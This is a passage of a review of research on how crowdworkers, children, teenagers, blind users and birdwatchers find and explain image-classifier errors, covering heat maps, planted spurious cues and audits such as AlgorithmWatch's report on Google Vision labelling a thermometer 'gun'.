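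The second round brought almost no improvement. Hong and colleagues reported an average F-score of 0.746 in the first round and 0.749 in the second. The F-score penalizes both missed and wrongly assigned labels and is 1 for perfect results. The only statistically clear change in training was for the worse, with fewer workers varying the background. Of the 22 workers who had said they would add more variety, 13 introduced a new kind, 5 may have increased a kind they already had, and 4 did neither.

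After the first round, another 22 workers said they would change nothing. Their average F-score was 0.981, compared with about 0.68 for everyone else. But each worker had set their own test, and photographing a jar from the same side every time makes the test easier. The choice of objects may also explain part of the difference, because 38 of the other 78 workers had chosen spices, which often come in similar jars. Comparing the classifiers properly would have required a common set of test pictures, which was impossible because everyone had different objects.

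The workers had little reason beyond the payment to care about the result, whereas blind users, for whom such recognizers are mainly intended, would depend on it. The page also showed labels without confidence scores, so a jar the recognizer barely identified looked the same as one it identified easily. Both conditions probably made the workers less thorough than a motivated user would be.

Hong and colleagues recommend helping people think of harder test pictures. *DuetML* (2024) describes a tool that uses a language model to do this. Among other things, the tool prompts the model to suggest unexpected categories, such as a lion for a classifier of cats and dogs. Such suggestions would teach a user that the classifier has no "none of these" label, but they would not reveal that a classifier fails to recognize a jar in the evening.

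### Children who swapped classifiers

Another way to get harder tests is to give the classifier to someone else. In *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children* (Dwivedi, Gandhi and colleagues, 2021), 14 children aged 7 to 13 trained classifiers to recognize origami shapes and then tried each other's. They used Google's Teachable Machine, which trains a classifier in the browser from webcam pictures. The version in the study used a small network already trained on ImageNet to turn each picture into features, then gave a new picture the label of the most similar training examples. It compared whole pictures, so the face or shirt behind a paper ghost could affect the label as much as the ghost itself.

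Classifiers trained with one child's face in the frame often failed with another's, an error the children had not found in their own tests. One child in the study, Alan, noticed that a classifier's confidence rose to 100% only when someone was in the background. An adult explained that another child, Denny, had been in the background during training, wearing a tie-dye shirt.

A girl called Sandy and an adult tested a classifier that had been trained to tell them apart. Its answer began to waver when the adult took off a scarf, and settled when the scarf went back on. When the adult put on Sandy's glasses, the answer changed. Sandy concluded that the classifier picks one object to focus on. The swaps show that the scarf and glasses affected the answer, but not that the classifier focuses on one object, because it compares features from the whole picture.

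Dwivedi and colleagues describe a 13-year-old, Kevin, whose blue coat appeared in the training pictures of a blue origami ghost. After an adult pointed this out, Kevin leaned out of the frame for the new pictures, so they showed more of the room than the old ones. The classifier's predictions still wavered, and Kevin blamed the light and suggested that the app cancel it out. Dwivedi and colleagues attribute the problem to the background instead. They are probably right, given how the pictures differed, but they do not report a test that changed only the background or only the light.

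Kevin and Ada both blamed the light, but neither is reported to have tested it, and very few of Hong's workers varied the light on purpose. Two anecdotes are too few to establish a pattern, but it would be worth studying whether people blame light more often than they test it.

Three other children moved the origami in a wave while taking training pictures, and some of them believed that the classifier recognized the movement. The classifier worked when they tested it themselves, but not when they presented it to the group. It processed one still picture at a time, so the wave had only added pictures of the origami in more positions. A boy called John solved the problem of faces in the background by covering the camera completely with a sticker. This also hid shapes, so the classifier could then tell only colors apart.

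Twelve adults took part in the sessions and often asked the question that led to a discovery. The children also belonged to a design team that regularly evaluated new technology. For both reasons, the children probably noticed more than most children would alone.

### Teenagers and planted faults

Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues (2024), in *Youth as Peer Auditors*, built classifiers with known faults, whereas in the studies above nobody knew the true cause of an error in advance. One classifier was trained on pictures in which a hand held every pencil but none of the other drawing tools, so it labeled a marker in a hand "pencil". Another was trained on pictures in which all the rabbits were white, and it labeled a brown rabbit "cat".

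Thirteen teenagers aged 14 and 15 tried such classifiers in interviews before and after a two-week workshop, where they trained their own classifiers and audited each other's. Auditing a system meant giving it many inputs and drawing conclusions from its outputs. Each team wrote down what its project should do and handed the project to auditors, who recorded every test in a table. A new group of auditors took over every five minutes so that many different people tried each project. The auditors found, for example, that a fighting game controlled by body poses worked well only in front of a plain white wall with one person in view.

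In interviews before the workshop, 5 of the 13 teenagers suggested that context had affected a classifier's answers, and 12 did so afterwards. A teenager called Jackie Star noticed that the classifier labelled any tool in a hand "pencil" and inferred that the training pictures of pencils had probably included hands, which was the planted fault.

The rise from 5 to 12 is encouraging, but the workshop may not be the only cause. Morales-Navarro and colleagues quote examples about the rabbit classifier from the earlier interviews, and about the pencil classifier and a sea-animal classifier from the later ones. If the researchers used different classifiers before and after the workshop, the teenagers had more context faults to find afterward. The main fault in the rabbit classifier was color, while the faults in the other two involved hands around pencils and dolphins photographed out of the water.

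The study also had no comparison group, so any benefit could have come from building classifiers, auditing them or both. The teenagers were interviewed in pairs, so one could repeat the other's idea, and after a few minutes the interviewer showed them the training pictures. The researchers knew the planted faults but did not score whether the explanations were correct. The average number of possible problems each teenager named rose from 6.9 to 12.8, but a longer list can contain more wrong guesses as well as more right ones.

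A guided workshop also provides little evidence of what young people do by themselves. Morales-Navarro and colleagues cite earlier research in which young people rarely tested their own models unless someone asked them to.

Some of this research has since moved from classifiers to programs that generate images. In *Learning About Algorithm Auditing in Five Steps* (2025), teenagers audited TikTok filters that their peers had made with generative AI. *Learning AI Auditing* (2025) is another case study of teenagers auditing a generative model. In both, the teenagers checked whether the generated pictures were biased. That question rarely has a single right answer, so these studies add little about how well people explain a classifier's wrong label.

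### Games that reward a wrong label

Some websites invite people to cause errors on purpose. *Breakable Machine* (Hilke, Pope and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser game for classes of 10- to 15-year-olds. The teacher picks a label, such as "doctor" or "astronaut", and the players use props, clothes, backgrounds and lighting to make a MobileNet classifier give them that label with high confidence. A screen at the front shows the best scores and the pictures that earned them, so players can copy and improve on each other's ideas. An earlier website, Erase Your Face, also let people try to defeat an image classifier.

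In the game, players search for household objects that make the classifier fail. In one example, it labeled an empty drinking glass "astronaut" with high confidence. Players can open a heat map and look through the training pictures, where every astronaut had a round glass visor. Hilke and colleagues suggest that the visors are the likely reason for the error. This guess is better founded than most because it rests on the training data as well as the result, but they do not report a test. Trying an opaque cup of the same shape would show whether the glass had to be transparent.

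Hilke and colleagues describe the game's design and leave measuring what children learn to later work. The scoreboard rewards confidence rather than explanation, which may get in the way of learning about causes. In one example, the heat map for "doctor" marked a white shirt, a shoestring and a pen in a pocket. A player who adds all three at once and moves to a brighter window may win the round without knowing which of the four changes helped.

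## Controlled studies: whether people identify the real cause of an error

Nobody could tell whether Ada's explanation for the shoe labeled "sandal" was right, and Morales-Navarro and colleagues did not score the teenagers' explanations. Other researchers have scored such explanations, and some have built tools that make them easier to test.

### Changing a picture and seeing the new label

*Interactive Classification for Deep Learning Interpretation* (Cabrera, Hohman and colleagues, 2018) describes a program for erasing parts of a photograph. The user paints over an area, the program fills it in to match the surroundings, and a small network such as MobileNet immediately classifies the result. In a photograph of boats at a dock, replacing a few masts with sky changed the top label from "dock" to "ocean liner". A photograph of a baseball player was still labeled correctly without the ball,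 glove or base.

The researchers picked these examples for a demonstration and report no test with users. The dock example also lacks a control. The filling may itself leave traces, so it would help to erase an equally large patch of plain sky and see whether "dock" still ranks first.

Alcorn and colleagues released their tool for posing rendered objects, but their error rates come from a random search, so they don't show what a person using the tool would find or conclude.

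*Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) presents Perturber, a web page that combines many such changes. It has more than 20 controls for turning a 3D dog or vehicle, changing its lighting and texture, or replacing the background. Users can compare an ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one, which was trained on pictures with small distortions designed to fool it so that it would resist such attacks.

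Five machine-learning researchers, three of whom co-wrote the Perturber paper, tried the tool. Three users were surprised by how easily zooming or turning the object disrupted the adversarially trained classifier, and two noticed that it was sensitive to the background. Sietzen and colleagues then checked both impressions on a different network. On a worst-case background test from *Noise or Signal*, the adversarially trained version classified 12.3% of images correctly and the ordinary version 22.3%, compared with 11.1% for guessing. The adversarially trained version's scores also varied more with the camera's direction than the ordinary version's for three of four rendered objects.

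The follow-up supports what the users noticed. However, part of the gap on the background test may exist because adversarially trained networks are usually less accurate on ordinary pictures too. One user said Perturber could show non-experts how easily classifiers fail, which is plausible, though the study included no non-experts.

### Snow behind the husky

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) measured whether an explanation helps people find a planted cue. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it labeled the animal a wolf if there was snow or a light area at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance.

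Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of which were correct. The two errors were a husky on snow labeled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labeled "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, a method that hides different parts of a picture, records how the classifier's score changes, and displays the parts that changed the score most.

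Of the 27 students, 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue before the explanations, and 25 did afterwards. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

The explanations probably caused much of this change, but no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without the explanations. A second look might have helped by itself, because the two errors already pointed to the snow. The "before" figure may also overstate how certain the students were, since everyone who mentioned snow had suggested other patterns as well. The students also knew that classifiers can learn shortcuts, so the results may not apply to lay users.

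### One red patch, several causes

The judges who read the students' answers accepted "snow" or "background". Either answer showed that a student distrusted the classifier for a good reason, but the exact cue the classifier used remains unclear. The researchers themselves describe it as snow or a light area.

A heat map cannot settle this. Suppose a classifier labels a husky on snow "wolf", and the map is red over the ground. The classifier may be responding to the texture of snow, to the brightness of the ground or to its lack of color, and the map would look the same in each case. Two more photographs of the same dog in the same pose could separate these explanations:

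| What the classifier responds to | Husky on a smooth white sheet | Husky on snow at dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Texture of snow | "husky" | "wolf" |
| Brightness | "wolf" | "husky" |
| Lack of color | "wolf" | "wolf" |

The user would have to lock the phone's exposure to stop the camera from brightening the snow at dusk. If the classifier labelled both pictures "husky", it might need a combination of cues, such as texture and brightness.

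A heat map can also point to the expected place while another cue affects the answer. Kirchler, Graf and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Requires Interactivity*, examined a network that classified faces as smiling or not. Several kinds of heat map marked mainly the mouth, which seemed to confirm that the network worked as intended. The researchers then edited the faces with an image generator. Darker skin and hair turned one uncertain answer into a confident "not smiling", and more makeup pushed the answer toward "smiling", although the mouth hardly changed. In some pictures, closing an open mouth had little effect on the answer.

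Kirchler and colleagues point out that heat maps are bad at showing the effects of color. They also acknowledge that darker skin in their edited pictures cannot always be told apart from dimmer light, so lighting may account for some of the effect. These case studies of individual faces show what a heat map can miss, but they don't measure how often users are misled.

### Plain examples, altered pictures and highlights

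Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) invented two animals made of blocks to compare several aids in a study of lay users, *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* Peeky's movable legs are tucked in toward the middle of its body, and Stretchy's extend outwards. They trained a classifier on pictures in which color and block shape were also linked to the type of animal, but background and posture were not.

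They recruited 240 people online, all with a degree, and kept the answers of 192 who had understood the task. Each person used one of three aids:

- **Plain examples:** 50 pictures sorted by the classifier's score, from a very certain "Peeky" to a very certain "Stretchy".
- **Altered pictures:** rows in which the same animal changes gradually from one type to the other, as the classifier separates them.
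- **Highlights:** groups of pictures with the regions marked that matched a pattern the classifier had learned.

Participants then judged whether each of five features was relevant to the classifier. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Feature (correct answer) | Plain examples | Altered pictures | Highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of legs (relevant) | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Color (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
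| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| *Average* | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

People who used highlights did worse than chance because the highlights led them to the wrong features. About 81% judged the background relevant, but only 46% judged the legs relevant. One participant noticed the same ambiguity as in the husky example, writing that a highlighted animal "could be because of color, shape or rotation".

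On average, altered pictures had no clear advantage over plain examples, but they did help people find the color cue. That cue was hard to see in the examples because both types of animal came in both colors. Many participants expected a relevant feature to match the classifier's answer in every picture, and most of those who did missed the color cue. A phone user can make the same mistake by deciding that light doesn't matter after one correct answer in the dark.

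But altered pictures also made people more likely to suspect the background. The background's color changed slightly along with the animal, and 12 of the 21 participants who noticed this concluded that it mattered. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends changing only one concept in each altered picture, and changing it enough for people to notice.

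The people who suspected the background were partly right. Changing only the background flipped 2.6% of the classifier's labels, compared with 3.9% for block shape, which counted as relevant. Unlike block shape, the background did not shift the scores in a consistent direction. A user who sees the label change after clearing the table may therefore have found a real effect that will not recur with another object.

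Schüßler's dissertation, *User-Centred Evaluations in Computer Vision*, includes this experiment and a study of heat maps. The heat maps drew people's attention to particular features, but overall, plain examples were about as effective as the more elaborate aids. This is useful for lay users, who can collect examples with any app, whereas the altered pictures in the experiment required a special type of network.

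### Cues that nobody suspects

Sixt's participants received a list of five features to judge. A heat map may be much less helpful to real users, who have no such list and may not know what to look for.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this with 200 people in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. They judged dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on a planted cue. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible misleading cues. Everyone then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

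| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Faulty classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A concept test measures how much a chosen concept, such as stripes, affects a label. It was the only aid that led people to reject the faulty classifier, and only after a warning. Without a warning, no explanation brought the median rating below 3, the middle of the scale.

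The researchers conclude that the explanations were ineffective when people did not know about the cue. This conclusion is a little too strong for heat maps and concept tests, which lowered the rating of the faulty classifier by a point even without a warning. Whether someone recommends a classifier is also an indirect measure of whether they have found a cue. In pilot studies for their own experiment, Sixt and colleagues found that people considered a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

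Measurements of the heat maps help to explain the weak results. One planted cue was a small text tag. The researchers scored each heat map on how closely it matched an ideal map that marked only the tag, with 1 as a perfect match. On dog pictures with the tag, four types of heat map scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for the faulty classifier and between 0.73 and 0.81 for a sound classifier that did not rely on the tag. A user who already suspected the tag would therefore see it marked for both classifiers and could wrongly conclude that the sound one was using it.

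The opposite error occurs when the cue is missing from the user's pictures. A heat map can mark only what is in the photograph, so someone who photographs dogs only indoors will never see snow marked in red. Blurred backgrounds were harder still to reveal with these methods, even when the researchers knew what to look for, probably because blur is a property of a whole region rather than an object in it. Phones add a similar blur in portrait mode.

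*Why Should I Trust You?* reports a more favorable result because its conditions were easier. Snow is a large, familiar feature, the students saw it both with and without a wolf, and they knew about shortcuts. The two experiments are compatible if explanations mostly help people who already suspect the right cause or have pictures that suggest it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It proposes scoring explanation methods by comparing explanations from classifiers that rely on a cue with explanations from classifiers that don't. The scores are useful for choosing a method, but a person with one app has no version that doesn't rely on the cue to compare it with.

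Adebayo and colleagues identified faulty classifiers by adding the cue to pictures and counting how often the label switched to the one linked to the cue, not by using heat maps. A classifier counted as faulty if the label switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue. Sixt and colleagues also established which features mattered by changing one at a time. A lay user can run a small version of the same test by putting a tag beside a dog and taking the picture again.

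### Heat maps of blurred and dark photographs

A poor photograph can change the heat map as well as the label. In an example from *Debiased-CAM* (Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim, 2022), a map for the label "fish" moved from the fish to the man holding it as the photograph became more blurred. Maps of outdoor scenes also drifted as software darkened the scenes from day to night.

The researchers trained a network to produce maps for blurred pictures that resembled the maps for the sharp originals. They then asked 155 people to identify what was in a picture with the help of a map. When the pictures were slightly blurred, people were wrong 18.2% of the time with ordinary maps and 9.5% with the corrected ones, which they also rated as more truthful. Neither kind of map helped much when the blur was strong.

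A corrected map is clearly better for recognizing the fish but may be worse for explaining an error. The researchers acknowledge that the ordinary map reflects what the network used in the blurred picture. If a classifier answers "dog" because the blurred man resembles one, a map that marks the fish will hide the cause. Truthfulness ratings would not reveal this, because people judged a map by whether it marked the object they expected.

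### Right answers without the right reason

Kittley-Davies, Alqaraawi and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Effect of Feedback from Different Computer Vision Processing Stages*, studied another kind of marker with 40 people without technical training. Participants used a tablet to make short animations by moving a cardboard figure across a printed background and photographing each step. The app lined up the photographs by finding keypoints, small distinctive spots such as corners, and matching them from one picture to the next. It failed if the background lacked detail.

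Ten people saw no markers. Another ten saw dots on all the keypoints, and ten saw dots only on those the app had matched with the previous photograph. The last ten saw a preview of the lined-up picture. In two of the tasks, participants chose a background and explained their choice, which gave 20 explanations per group.

| What participants saw | Correct explanations (out of 20) |
|---|---|
| No markers | 10 |
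| All keypoints | 8 |
| Matched keypoints | 14 |
| Preview of the result | 16 |

Several people who saw all the keypoints thought the dots showed where the app had found the moving figure. Two of them chose a plain background to make the figure easier to find, although the app needed the opposite. They were puzzled when dots appeared on a cloud but did not change their minds. The difference between 8 and 10 is too small to show that the dots did harm, but it doesn't suggest that they helped either. Matched keypoints looked the same on the screen but seemed to work better, probably because they meant roughly what people assumed, that the app had recognized something.

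The people who saw no markers chose a suitable background all 20 times but gave a correct reason only 10 times. Two of the three backgrounds would have worked, and some people picked the one they liked. This shows that success is a poor measure of understanding. The app did not name objects, so the result is only indirect evidence about classifiers.

Predicting a classifier's answers is a stricter test. In a 2019 experiment by Bos, Glasgow and colleagues, people did not get better with practice at predicting an image classifier's answers. They also tended to assume that it saw pictures as they did.

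The follow-up, *Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022), tested whether showing people similar pictures would help. The researchers asked 149 online workers to predict whether a classifier would label pictures as baseball. There were three rounds of 20 pictures, and participants learned the classifier's answer after each one. From the second round, one group continued to see single pictures, while the other also saw the four pictures that the classifier's network treated as most similar.

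The group with single pictures averaged 12.0, 13.4 and 12.8 correct predictions in the three rounds, and the group with similar pictures averaged 12.3, 13.9 and 14.3. The improvement was statistically clear, but the classifier was right on 14 pictures in each round, so someone who always predicted that it would be right would have scored 14 without learning anything about its errors. Only the group with similar pictures passed that score, by 0.3 in the third round.

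Even the better score may not reflect understanding. People did best when most of the similar pictures belonged to the class that the classifier would choose, so they may have just picked the majority class. The extra pictures also lowered people's own accuracy at telling whether the original picture showed baseball or another sport, from 98.9% to about 93%.

Some participants did revise their ideas. One came to believe that the field and the uniforms mattered more than bats and gloves. That would fit Cabrera's baseball player, who was still labeled correctly without a glove, but the two studies used different classifiers and neither tested the idea. Participants also had little time to learn from sixty pictures, and they could not choose or change a picture to test an idea.

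### One edit at a time

In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) showed 24 participants mock-ups of a bird classifier with different kinds of explanation. In one version, participants could change parts of the bird themselves using six menus, for example by turning a red wing blue, and the label and explanation changed in response.

In 61 of 72 trials, participants worked systematically, changing one part of the bird at a time and restoring it before trying the next. Half of them still found the editing overwhelming. Six menus with two options each gave 64 possible birds, and one change could alter several parts of the explanation. Participants did not rate their understanding of the classifier significantly higher with editing than with a fixed explanation. These ratings don't measure whether they understood it correctly, and because the study used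 a mock-up, there was no real cause of an error for them to identify.

The researchers suggest preventing users from making more than one edit at once. This would make each result easier to interpret, but it would hide cues that can replace each other. If either a red wing or a black head is enough for the label "blackbird", changing only one leaves the label the same. The user may then conclude that neither matters, a mistake that changing both would reveal.

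Panigrahi and colleagues also warn that users might keep editing until the result agrees with what they already believe. Someone who suspects that lighting caused the error could try five lamps, find one that changes the label and stop. Writing down the expected result before each picture, and trying at least one change that should have no effect if the explanation is right, would make this harder.

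### Reasons given in words

Users can ask a chat assistant why it gave a label, and its answer may be easier to follow than a heat map. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) considers people who rely on such answers but cannot see the picture, such as blind users. It cites earlier research showing that explanations in words can mislead people when the model's answer is wrong. In its example, a model explains an answer by mentioning made-up shadows that suggest a high sun, and leaves out the time on a clock. The paper proposes scores for the quality of such explanations, but a high-quality explanation does not necessarily give the real cause of the answer.

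A user who can see the picture can reject an explanation that mentions nonexistent shadows, but an explanation that fits the picture is harder to judge. Suppose an assistant labels a suitcase "forklift" and gives the two upright bars of its handle as the reason. The bars are there, but the model may have chosen the label for some other reason and then produced a plausible description of a forklift. To test the explanation, the user can push the handle down, photograph the suitcase again from the same place, and submit the new photo in a separate conversation so that the first answer cannot influence the second. If the answer is still "forklift", the bars were not necessary for the error.

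## Interviews and public reports: errors found in everyday use

Sighted users can compare a label with the photograph and reject one that obviously doesn't fit. Blind people who use a phone to identify groceries or clothes can't do this, and novice birdwatchers can see the bird but may not know what it is. Researchers have studied how both groups notice errors and what they do about them. Other errors became public because someone posted a surprising result.

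### Fifteen groceries at home

For *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) delivered a phone and 15 packaged groceries to the homes of 12 blind and low-vision people. The phone's app used an Inception-v3 network retrained on 3,375 photographs of these products. Nine blind people had taken the photographs in an earlier study by Lee and colleagues, where they trained their own recognizers, so the training pictures probably had some of the same framing problems as the new ones. The app returned "Don't know" if its highest confidence was below 40% or its confidence was spread too evenly across the labels.

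Participants picked up one product at a time and photographed it until the app read out a label. They then said whether they thought the label was right and how certain they were. Each person went through all 15 products twice.

About 24% of the app's labels were wrong, and participants caught about half of these errors. Their checking was still useful, since only about 14% of the labels they accepted were wrong. When they rejected a label, they were right about 79% of the time.

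Touch probably explains much of this result. One participant knew that a label was wrong because chicken broth feels more liquid than diced tomatoes. But a can of Coca-Cola feels the same as a can of Diet Coke, so people can't tell them apart by touch. Another participant noticed a mistake only when the app labeled two cans of sparkling water "apricot", because the list of products included just one apricot can. At home, people may remember what they bought, but they don't have a complete list to check against.

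Participants said they were certain or very certain in 84% of the cases where they accepted a wrong label, almost as often as when they accepted a right one (90%). Practice did not help them find errors. They caught 51% of errors in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. They decided faster in the second round but were less certain, partly because the app sometimes gave the same product a different label.

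### What people changed after "Don't know"

The app answered "Don't know" 216 times. Hong and Kacorri recorded what participants changed before the next photograph.

| Change | Cases |
|---|---|
| Turned the object to show another side | 119 |
| Moved the camera to show another side | 29 |
| Moved the object to another place | 23 |
| Held the object differently | 17 |
| Changed the camera's distance | 11 |
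| Changed nothing | 10 |
| Other, such as hiding the background with paper | 7 |

Turning the object is a sensible first choice because the front of a package usually has the name and picture that set it apart, and a blind person may not know which side is the front. Participants needed about two extra photographs, on average, for each product that got a "Don't know". The study does not report which changes led to a correct label. If a user keeps taking pictures until the app gives any label, each new picture is another chance for a wrong label to pass the 40% limit.

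None of the 216 changes involved the light, although the researchers looked for such changes. Participants mostly sat at a table, which limited what they could do, and a totally blind person may not know that a room is dim. The sighted online workers who trained classifiers at home also rarely varied the light on purpose. In the interviews, three of the 12 participants said they looked for places with plenty of natural light when taking photographs, and one of them moved things to avoid shadows.

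Framing was a more common worry. Nine of the 12 found it difficult, and one explained, "I don't know how far away from the object to hold the phone." Holding the phone too close cuts off part of the package, while holding it too far away makes the package look smaller and brings in more of the background. A framing error can therefore change both the viewpoint and the context.

### Checking by touch, sound and telephone

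People have more ways to check an answer in everyday life than in an experiment. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people in autumn 2023 about apps they used regularly (*Misfitting With AI*, 2024). All of them used Microsoft's Seeing AI, which reads text and describes scenes. Seven also used Be My AI, which describes photographs with OpenAI's GPT-4 and answers follow-up questions.

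Several participants checked answers with their other senses. One shook cans to tell beans from tomatoes. Another correctly recognized a package of corn on the cob by touch after getting the answer "possibly ice pop or possibly ice cream bar". A third asked Be My AI to read the extension number on a work phone and found out it was wrong when a call to that number reached a school counselor.

Some participants compared two apps. One participant photographed a room and got a clock from one app and a hat from the other, so at least one app was wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret, because both apps may be wrong. If each app is wrong on 20% of pictures, both will be wrong on only 4% if their errors are unrelated, but on the full 20% if they fail on the same pictures, in which case the second app adds nothing. Classifiers tend to share errors, as the tests with turned objects showed, so touching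 the object is usually a better check than asking another app.

Participants also judged whether an answer was plausible for the place. In a bar that one participant knew well, Be My AI listed brands that the bar did not sell. The participant guessed that the model had seen one tequila and made up another beside it. If so, context caused the error, but testing this would require photographing a single bottle against a plain wall. Another participant doubted that a school staff room had a vending machine because none of their earlier schools had one there, but a colleague confirmed that it did.

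A long description is harder to check than a single label because it contains more details that could be wrong. If each of ten details is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time. Follow-up questions may not help. Be My AI described one user's white cane as a hiking pole and repeated the error when the user asked whether it was a cane. It apologized for giving a wrong phone number, but only calling the number had revealed the error. These examples come from a 2023 model, so they are weak evidence of how often a 2026 assistant makes such errors.

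Many participants could not tell whether an error came from the app or from their own aim. When Seeing AI reads documents, it names the edges of the page that are in view, but users have to work out which way to move the phone and how far. One participant had trouble with a round medicine bottle, which has to be turned because the text continues out of sight. Participants preferred directions like those of a sighted helper, such as "go more to the left".

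Alharbi and colleagues also cite a diary study by Gonzalez and colleagues, in which blind people sometimes tested a scene-description app on images they already knew. With enough such images, a user could estimate the app's error rate, at least for similar pictures. Users cannot estimate it from the errors they notice during normal use, because they miss some.

### Birdwatchers who adapted their photographs

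Merlin is a free app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology that identifies birds from photographs or sound recordings. In 2022, researchers interviewed 20 regular users, from beginners to ornithologists, and published the results in two papers. *Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) focuses on trust. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) covers what users wanted to know about the app and how they tried to get better results from it.

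One experienced user had developed rules for photographs. This user left out blurred pictures and those where something blocked the bird, preferred a clear side view in acceptable light, and sometimes raised the contrast or brightness before submitting a picture.

The rules are plausible. Side views are common in bird photographs, so the app's training set probably contained many of them. But a person who stops submitting blurred pictures can't learn whether they would have failed. The contrast rule would be the easiest to test, because the user could submit the same file with and without the edit, keeping the bird, angle and background identical. Repeating this with 20 photographs would show whether the edit usually helps.

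Two other users did try controlled changes to what they submitted, such as shortening a sound recording or removing the location, and watched how the answer changed. The location is context from outside the picture. If the answer changes when a user removes the location but keeps the photograph, the location must have affected the answer.

Users also judged answers by how common the bird was in the area, which makes sense even if the app is usually right. Suppose 1 in 1,000 birds photographed in a park belongs to a rare species, and a classifier recognizes 90% of these birds but also gives their name to 1% of the others. In 10,000 photographs, it will use the rare name correctly about 9 times and wrongly about 100 times, so only about 8% of those answers will be right. However, Merlin can already take location and season into account, so a user who discounts a rare bird again may be too skeptical.

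Most of the 20 users thought the app was right nine or ten times out of ten, but beginners had little basis for judging. One beginner called it perfect so far, then added, "I don't know enough to know if it would be making mistakes." More experienced users compared the bird's bill or markings with reference photographs, or asked other birdwatchers. The researchers interviewed only people who still used the app regularly, so they did not hear from anyone who had given up on it because of errors.

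*Help Me Help the AI* also tested reactions to mock-ups of heat maps and other explanations. Some users complained that a heat map did not tell them what to do differently, and one asked whether it would lead anyone to take a different photo. The paper points to an earlier service, VizWiz, as a better model. Blind people used VizWiz to send a photograph and a question to remote workers, and the photographs were often blurred, tilted or badly framed. Its developers added automatic prompts about lighting, centering and distance, which told people how to improve the next picture.

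### Sheep in unusual places

Some users look for errors out of curiosity. In 2018 Janelle Shane, who writes about odd results from AI, tried an image-labeling program on pictures of sheep. It reported sheep in empty green fields and missed them in unusual places. Lexica (2018), in *Does anyone have a picture of sheep in a really unusual place?*, a post on the forum MetaFilter, quotes some of the results:

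| Picture | Label |
|---|---|
| Sheep indoors | cat |
| Sheep or goat in a person's arms | dog |
| Sheep painted orange | flower |
| Goat in a tree | bird |

The empty fields are the strongest evidence that the program used context, because those pictures contained no sheep. The other results are harder to interpret. A person holding a sheep adds an object to the picture, hides part of the animal and changes its pose. Orange paint changes the sheep, not its surroundings. The pictures also showed different animals in different light. A better test of the indoor result would be to photograph one sheep from the same side and distance in a field, a bare barn and a living room.

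Even so, the examples were useful because they suggested specific tests. They fit the laboratory results for images with swapped backgrounds, and anyone can understand them without knowing how a classifier works.

### A thermometer and the color of a hand

In April 2020, AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated systems, reported that Google's image-labeling service had labeled a picture of a dark-skinned person holding an infrared thermometer "gun" (Kayser-Bril, 2020, *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises*). The mistake is understandable because an infrared thermometer has a grip like a pistol's, but the service labeled a similar picture of a light-skinned person "electronic device".

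Photographs of different people can differ in many ways, but AlgorithmWatch also compared two versions of the same image. In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril explains that the service labeled a thermometer "gun" in a dark hand and "tool" when the same hand had a light overlay. The thermometer, grip and framing stayed the same, so the overlay must have caused the change in label.

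Besides changing the color, the overlay may have hidden the skin's texture or weakened the edge between the hand and the thermometer. A second overlay in the hand's original color would be a useful control. If the label stayed "gun", that would suggest that the color, not the editing, had changed the label. Repeating the test with many hands and objects would show how common the problem was.

Google apologized and called the result unacceptable. It said that it had found objects mislabeled as firearms "across a range of skin tones" and "no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone". The first finding does not rule out bias, because errors can occur across skin tones and still be more common for one group. A service might, for example, mislabel 2% of thermometers in light hands and 6% of those in dark hands. Only a comparison of error rates on otherwise similar photographs can settle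 the question.

Google also adjusted its confidence scores, and according to Kayser-Bril, its service now shows the label "gun" only when its confidence is very high. A stricter limit prevents some false alarms but also hides some correct labels. If the limit rose from 50% to 80%, a thermometer scored at 60% for "gun" would no longer get that label, but neither would a real gun scored at 70%. Hand color could still affect the scores, and some thermometers in dark hands might still be labeled "gun".

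In a later test, AlgorithmWatch darkened the skin of cartoon characters, which in most cases led Google's service to label them as animals instead of humans. Apple's photo software had also put pictures of Black people under "Animal", but a white colleague at AlgorithmWatch had seen the same label on pictures of her children. Google said it was investigating, and Apple did not reply. Kayser-Bril lists several possible causes, including too few Black people in the training pictures and racist labeling by the people who prepared them, and notes that only an independent audit could identify the right one.

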